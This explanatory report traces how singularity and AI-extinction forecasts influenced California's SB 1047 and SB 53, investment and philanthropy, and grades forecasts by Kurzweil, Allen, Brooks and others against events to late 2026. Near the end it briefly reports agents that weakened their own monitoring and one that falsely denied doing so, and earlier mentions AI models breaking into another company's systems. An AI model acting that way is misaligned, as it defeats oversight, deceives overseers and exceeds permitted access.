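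California's AI bill SB 1047 reached the governor in 2024. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, cite it as a case of extinction talk turning into policy. They call its framing "distinctly alarmist" and quote its aim of reducing catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Those words come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, not from the bill that the legislature passed. The analysis begins with an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and later repeats that phrase in praising the bill. An encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, then presented the committee's words about unknown models as what the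 bill was "intended to" do. The alarm in the committee's description is well documented, but readers who learned about the bill from that description could easily mistake it for the bill's text.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to some expensive modified versions of them. It defined "critical harm" as:

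- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other threats to public safety of similar gravity.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write and publish a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

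Supporters acknowledged on their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that models did not yet have the "extreme capabilities" the bill was about, but thought they might within a couple of years. Zvi Mowshowitz read the text closely for his *Guide to SB 1047* and concluded that its main effect would be transparency. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups. In a discussion on Hyperdimensional, a policy newsletter, one participant feared that the cost of training would fall until the rules applied to much smaller developers. The final text largely dealt with this, because it would have exempted any new model that cost less than $100 million to train, however powerful.

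The shutdown duty covered only models the developer still controlled, though some opponents also worried that developers would have to build a permanent off switch into models that anyone can download.

The link between the bill and the warnings is partly documented. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction sentence, and its political arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. The bill also drew on concepts from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, although that order came five months after the sentence. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 because he objected to which models it covered, as Foley & Lardner (2024) report.

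Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. It kept public safety plans and whistleblower protections. To reduce opposition, legislators had dropped independent audits and raised the annual revenue that makes a company a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. In an earlier analysis, the same committee noted that the new bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The law therefore lacks the part of SB 1047 closest to Bostrom's worry about control, and mostly makes companies disclose what they do.

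Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they write that the ties between Vice President JD Vance, Thiel and Andreessen helped bring the extinction agenda into American policymaking. Andreessen and Thiel both distrust attempts to restrain AI, so their influence is more likely to have weakened laws meant to prevent AI from causing extinction than to have produced them.

### Burnham's compact

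On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. These aims are much weaker than the prohibition the 2025 signatories wanted.

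Burnham's tipping point is recognizably Good's argument from 1965, which is strong evidence that the idea has reached heads of government. It is weaker evidence that the idea caused the proposal, because OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems, and a prime minister who had never heard of the singularity could have wanted rules after that. On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own call for people to stay in control, and Amodei published the second part of his essay on slowing the field. Without evidence that the three coordinated, the shared date is only a coincidence, although they were plainly responding to the same events.

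In 2024, by contrast, California's legislators had no such break-in to respond to, and supporters of SB 1047 admitted that the danger was still in the future. The bill is therefore better evidence than Burnham's compact that forecasts can influence what legislators do.

### Investors and donors

The effect of forecasts on investment is hard to isolate because few companies raise money on a forecast alone. The closest thing to a clean test is Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. Its founders announced that they would make only one product, a safe superintelligence. In September, Reuters reported that the company had raised $1 billion, although it had nothing to sell. The forecast was clearly part of what investors paid for. They were also paying for Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT, and may have expected a larger company to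 buy the team if the plan failed.

Thiel's investment in DeepMind in 2010 is similar, since the founders wanted to build AGI and had no product. The evidence is weaker for later, larger investments. Anthropic used the forecast in its pitch to investors, but it was also making a profit. Zuckerberg named superintelligence as Meta's goal, but he had good commercial reasons to spend heavily on AI anyway. The forecast plausibly influenced both cases, but nobody can say how much less Anthropic's investors or Meta would have spent without it.

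The link is documented for philanthropy, because donors gave money specifically to reduce the risks that Bostrom and others described. Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk research are the main example, and some of its money went to the Center for AI Safety. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone was about thirty times the total of those grants up to 2024. But even comparatively small sums can influence politics. The centre's one-sentence statement on AI risk reached the European Parliament within four months, and its political arm helped get a bill to Newsom's desk. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

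### ChatGPT and China

ChatGPT's success explains much of the timing. Vinge and Bostrom had published their warnings years earlier, but the three open statements, von der Leyen's speech and SB 1047 all came after ChatGPT's release. Some founders and donors had believed the forecasts long before then, but legislators apparently needed a product to make them believable. But ChatGPT alone doesn't explain the content of the laws, because someone worried only about that chatbot would have had little reason to write rules for models that act on their own and commit crimes.

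Competition with China is another strong reason to spend on AI, and it also predates ChatGPT. China's 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition", and the American documents that Bareis and Katzenbach read included promises to keep the United States in the lead. Governments had military and economic reasons to compete in AI that did not depend on superintelligence.

But competition partly depends on belief in the forecasts. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AGI to transform society have a strong incentive to build it first, which intensifies the race. A government can tolerate coming second if it expects AI to be merely useful, much as many countries buy their airliners from abroad, but it would see second place as defeat if it expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest. Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage can therefore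 push governments to hurry, although he meant it as a warning.

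## How have the forecasts and the sceptics' objections fared by late 2026?

Events in 2026 have counted against sceptics who expected AI research to slow down, though those who expected AI to spread slowly through the economy have mostly been right so far. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, looks much more plausible than it did when his critics first attacked it, but his forecasts about human bodies and brains have hardly begun to come true.

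### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves predicted that there would be no singularity by 2045. Their essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near", appeared shortly before that year's Singularity Summit, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* notes.

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045 because of what he called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. He also thought AI research was far from its goal and not improving exponentially.

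In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was paraphrasing. Kurzweil's best counterargument was that the genome contains far too little information to specify trillions of different circuits, so the brain must repeat the same designs many times. He estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes. But this limits only the length of the instructions, and scientists can still find it very hard to work out what short instructions do.

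AI Impacts found a simpler weakness in Allen's essay, which gave no measure of how fast brain science or AI was advancing or how far either had to go. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether progress was too slow to reach the singularity by 2045.

The 2045 deadline is still 19 years away, but Allen's main premise has held up poorly. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post about the dispute, highlights his claim that advanced software would require first understanding human cognition. Developers instead built language models by training them on enormous amounts of text, and they still don't fully understand either the brain or the models. Kurzweil had also expected much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, so if his forecast for 2029 proves correct, he will have been right about computing power but largely wrong about how the software would be developed.

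### Could self-improvement fade out?

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam quantified the objection that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can solve a design problem twice as hard, but that makes its successor only √2 times as intelligent, a gain of about 41 percent. The next two gains are about 19 and 9 percent. Even if they continued forever, these gains would only double the first AI's intelligence. If difficulty grew in proportion to intelligence, each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last and the growth would not stop.

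Naam didn't know which of these assumptions was right, and nobody else does either. His example shows that a machine could improve itself for ever without causing an intelligence explosion.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a similar argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He accepted that machines might match or surpass people but doubted that they would then improve themselves at a runaway pace. He argued that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, because a dog that thought much faster still wouldn't play chess. A machine can also get better at a task without getting better at improving itself, and some problems grow so quickly in difficulty that even exponentially faster computers make only steady progress on them. Walsh could therefore be right about the singularity even if human-level AI arrives in 2029.

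### Brooks keeps score

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory who helped create the Roomba robot vacuum, was more dismissive. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes an essay from the same year in which he listed the singularity among "things that are not going to happen", along with AI that has different values from ours and might try to destroy us. He described seven common mistakes in predictions about AI, the last of which is underestimating how long people take to adopt a technology after it is demonstrated.

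On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He has a good case for this on robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he reports no solid demonstration of a robot that can help an elderly person out of bed or carry a parcel from a van into a house. He had predicted that neither kind of robot would be in use before 2028, and he marked both predictions correct 18 months early.

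Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. The predictions were useful at the time because he set them against very optimistic forecasts from companies, but a high score doesn't show that he can tell when something will happen.

He also scores himself generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI, something "beyond deep learning", would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, but he now counts them as that thing even though they are a form of deep learning.

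Brooks still expects no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none with a six-year-old's understanding of its own existence before 2050. These predictions are about machines with bodies, or at least with a continuing life in the world, so an AI that proves theorems does not refute them.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor turned the point about adoption into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs, and the two expected AI to take decades to transform the economy too. They also rejected the idea that greater intelligence automatically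 brings power, because people decide what a system is allowed to control.

Adoption figures so far fit their view. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports survey data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup (2026) found that 16 percent of US employees use it at work every day. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

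But an intelligence explosion would only require a few laboratories to adopt AI, and their staff can start using a new model on the day they finish training it. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals and insurance companies, is therefore weak evidence against sudden progress in AI, though it is good evidence against sudden economic change.

Narayanan and Kapoor have partly accepted this. They explained in a later guide that "normal" didn't mean small or predictable. In November 2025, they and the team that wrote *AI 2027* published a list of views they shared. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon it was likely to arrive.

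### Two academic reviews

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi of the University of Tunis tested Good and Bostrom's argument against three years of evidence and found no sustained self-improvement. He reported that experiments with it produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that humans had devised every major advance in model design. He argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make everyone more sceptical.

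The sixty years without an intelligence explosion since Good's forecast should make people somewhat more sceptical of it, but not much. Good predicted an explosion only once a machine could design machines better than people can. No machine could do that in those years, so he would not have expected an explosion.

El Louadi's two charts are weaker still. One shows the "observed" fall in models' errors as a smooth line, with no sign of acceleration. But he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a standard formula that would have produced a smooth line whether or not real models were accelerating. The other shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

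In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of peer-reviewed work for papers on existential risk from AI. They found 233 entries and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. Many papers defined AI by its competition with humans, and a considerable number went from discussing AI's abilities to assuming that it would become conscious or self-aware. Others gave precise probabilities of catastrophe, which the reviewers thought made speculation look like measurement.

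Their most useful finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the money, chips, data centres or politics that any future AI would depend on. One exception was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow growth.

The criticism about consciousness doesn't apply to Bostrom, whose argument requires only a machine that plans well. The reviewers also excluded books, blogs and reports, though they note that these dominate the debate. *Superintelligence* was therefore not among the 81, and *AI 2027*, which does discuss chips and China, came out after the search.

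### What happened in 2026

In less than a year, AI results contradicted El Louadi's claim that new ideas come only from people. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found the core of another refutation with no human input. In November mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a famous question that had been open for decades.

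These results are very strong evidence about mathematical reasoning but weaker evidence about other work, because a computer can check a proof in full, and nobody can check a business plan or a theory of ageing that way.

The clearest evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research, which is the feedback loop Good described, though people are still involved. The public version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

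In an explosion, the speed of progress keeps rising, so a single doubling doesn't qualify, and comparing two periods can't show whether the rise will continue. The fading process Naam describes would also begin with a burst of progress.

Later in November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, the logarithm of the perplexity score on which Altman and Brockman want to base limits. METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This is the break in the trend that El Louadi said had never appeared. The record covers only OpenAI's models and one kind of text, the company's own computer code, so other models may not show the same break.

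The bottlenecks Thorstad describes are real, but they have not yet slowed AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Progress sped up anyway, which suggests that better methods made up for the slower growth in hardware.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts sharply on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. But the main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the update adds little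 for anyone who has already taken METR's finding into account.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Date | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 (Kurzweil) | Supports it for work on a computer, but not for physical work |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2030 (Vinge) | Supports it, with less certainty |
| Merger with machines | 2045 (Kurzweil) | Hardly touches it |
| Radical life extension | From about 2029 (Kurzweil) | Counts against the date |
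| Loss of control | None (Vinge, Bostrom) | Supports the early warnings, does not touch permanent loss |

How well the first forecast is faring depends heavily on what "human-level" means. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, rose from 8 percent in early 2025 to 74 percent in November 2026. But Kurzweil said that AI would do everything any human being can do, which includes physical tasks such as carrying a parcel upstairs.

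Kurzweil's Turing test prediction has a similar problem. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, but its rules require two-hour interviews with each judge, which is a much harder test.

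Vinge predicted a mind greater than any human one by his deadline. AI already exceeds nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, and the AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that it will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. I think Vinge is now more likely than not to prove right, or very nearly right, about machine ability. That would not settle his other prediction, that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

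Brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer, but no device adds machine intelligence to anybody's thinking. Kurzweil expected such devices later, so the evidence does not contradict him yet. But his dates create a difficulty, because if machines match people in 2029 and the merger with them reaches its full effect in 2045, people will spend 16 years living beside separate machines that are at least their equals, which is the period Vinge and Bostrom worried about.

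In a 2016 interview with Playboy, Kurzweil said that by around 2029 medicine would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. American life expectancy was about 79 in 2024, roughly the same as in 2014. AI may speed up the search for treatments, but researchers still have to wait to see how long people live before they can show that a drug extends life.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. It then described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them, and one of the agents falsely denied doing so. Brooks was too quick to rule out such behaviour. But METR's October review agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards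 and training. That is worrying given METR's November estimate of how quickly capabilities are growing.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's score of 86 percent covers 147 predictions for 2009, most of them from a book he had published ten years earlier. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they came true within a few years of the date. Without those 12, the score falls to 78 percent.

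Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions. They rated fewer than half of those for 2009 as true or mostly true. They rated about a quarter of those for 2019 as true or mostly true, and about two thirds as false or mostly false.

The graders disagree partly because many of the predictions are vague. Kurzweil expected people to have computers in their clothing, and a grader must decide whether a phone in a pocket counts. Others were clear but wrong, such as his prediction that by 2009 people would dictate most text to speech recognition software. A percentage also gives every prediction the same weight, so ten correct guesses about portable computers would outweigh one wrong guess about machine intelligence. His record is therefore a poor guide to whether he is right about 2029, and recent progress in AI is a much better one.

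### Roose's readers, and people who changed their minds

Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to build superintelligence, came out on 6 October 2026 and became a best-seller. Roose, a former New York Times columnist who now writes for The Atlantic, had predicted in March 2025 that a company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. In the book he worries that people are "running out of time to align" superintelligent machines with human values. Kirkus Reviews (2026) called it the best single explanation of how AI came about and what might happen next.

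Interviewers mostly asked about danger and belief. The headline of CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) quotes him calling the machines "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) presents the book as a reminder that the executives had been fighting over the possibility of rogue AI for at least a decade.

Bacharach's (2026) review for The New Republic, *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, is more sceptical. He begins by conceding that people who still call tools like ChatGPT useless are wrong, and says he had it list the book's many characters for him. But he thinks the public is right to distrust an industry whose leaders are "by turns messianic and apocalyptic". His doubts are mostly about the people building superintelligent machines, whereas Allen doubted that researchers could build them by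 2045.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has moved further. In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he argued that superintelligent AI within a century was possible but less likely than other nerds supposed. In November 2026, after a run of AI proofs in his own field, he wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. His colleague Lance Fortnow called one of those proofs, of VP ≠ VNP, the year's most important result in their field, but kept to his old prediction that he would not see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine".
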